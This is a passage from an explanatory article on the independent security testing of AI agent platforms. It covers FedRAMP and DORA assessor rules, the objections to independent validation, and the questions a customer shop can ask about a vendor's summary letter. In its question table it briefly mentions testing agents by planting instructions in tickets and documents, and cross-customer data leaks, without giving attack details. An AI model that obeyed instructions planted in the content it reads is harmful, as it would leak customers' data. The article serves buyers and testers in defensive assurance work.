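Accreditation also doesn't prove recent practice. When FedRAMP proposed requiring assessors to carry out assessments, some firms objected that they had paid for accreditation solely so they could sell advice, according to FedRAMP's response. Assessors must now complete at least two assessments every two years. A separate FedRAMP proposal would require penetration testers to pass a practical exercise, which is better evidence of skill than a written exam certificate. A buyer can ask for similar evidence on a smaller scale, such as a redacted report from an earlier agent test.

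### The case for independence and the objections to it

The main argument for independence is that somebody without a stake in a good result has to look at the evidence. The company wants to sell the platform, the testing firm wants to be hired again, and shops A and B can't inspect the code. New people also bring different assumptions, as with the forgotten mailbox. It is less clear how much independence improves a test in practice. CodeWall's founder said that outside penetration tests had missed the flaw in McKinsey's assistant for years, so a clean report from an outsider doesn't guarantee that a platform is secure.

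Cost is the most common objection. Six days of validation add 30% to a 20-day test, which is hard to justify for a tool that only summarises public manuals but easier for an agent that can issue refunds. Customers can also share the cost. Where a test might harm a technology supplier's other customers or their data, DORA lets several financial firms join one pooled test, for which the supplier hires the outside tester. Shops that rent the assistant could also pool their tests, as could the many companies that send email through the supplier's server.

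Companies also worry about showing outsiders their system prompts, code and working attacks. Validators can read these on the company's machines and leave without copies. Withholding the material would undermine the validation, and FedRAMP tells assessors to examine the actual measures, including code where appropriate, not just documents and screenshots. The provider's model does limit validation, because validators can send it prompts but neither they nor the company can inspect it.

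A third problem is that few people know both penetration testing and AI agents well. The European Commission anticipated shortages even for conventional threat-led tests. Its regulation lets a firm, in exceptional circumstances, hire testers who lack some of the required experience if the firm reduces the resulting risks and records how. The official confirmation of the test is supposed to disclose one such exception, but the regulation cites a paragraph that doesn't exist, probably because the numbering changed after the draft. For an AI platform, pairing an accredited tester with an AI specialist is probably better than requiring one person to be both.

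The most serious objection is that a certificate can remain valid after the version that the testers examined has been replaced. If the company releases an update every week, a certificate valid for a year will cover about 52 versions, most of them untested. ETSI (2026) argues that point-in-time audits are no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing, and has published a method for automated, continuous assessment. This method would help with repeatable checks but not with devising new attacks, so the company still needs to follow ETSI's advice in EN 304 223 to treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security testing.

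### Reading a summary letter

Customers often see only a summary of the report. Suppose shop B receives this letter: "An independent, accredited firm tested our AI platform in November 2026. No critical vulnerabilities remain open." The letter could be accurate even if a stranger can still read shop B's tickets, because the testers rated that leak High rather than Critical.

Under DORA, by comparison, the authority issues an attestation after a threat-led test, formally confirming that the firm carried out the test according to the rules. The attestation must give the start and end dates, the functions in scope, any of those functions left untested, the outside suppliers that took part, whether the testers were employees, the length of the active phase and the documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to include any findings, so even this official document is evidence that a proper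 test took place, not that the firm passed.

Shop B should ask the company these questions:

| Question | Answer that should worry shop B |
|---|---|
| Which version did the firm test, and what has changed since? | "The platform is continuously updated", with no version or list of changes |
| What was out of scope or only partly tested? | "Nothing", although the email supplier never consented |
| Did the testers plant instructions in tickets and documents while the tools were connected? | "We tested the model with a library of harmful prompts" |
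| Could another shop's worker, or a stranger, obtain our data? | A general statement about encryption |
| Which findings are still open, at every severity, and who accepted the risk? | Only the number of critical findings |
| Who chose the scope, and has the firm advised on or sold any part of the platform? | "The firm is accredited" |
| Did anyone else repeat some of the tests, including clean ones, and did any fail? | "The firm has its own quality process" |

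The company can answer all of these without revealing how any attack works. It could also show shop B the coverage matrix under a confidentiality agreement. If it refuses both, shop B should give the letter little weight and ask for the right to commission its own test.

A buyer can look some of this up for services in FedRAMP. Since November 2, the public marketplace has listed the third-party resources within each service's assessed scope, according to FedRAMP (2026). If an assistant depends on an outside model whose provider isn't on that list, the buyer should ask why. Under FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026), providers should also generally make public their current assessor and the date of the next report.
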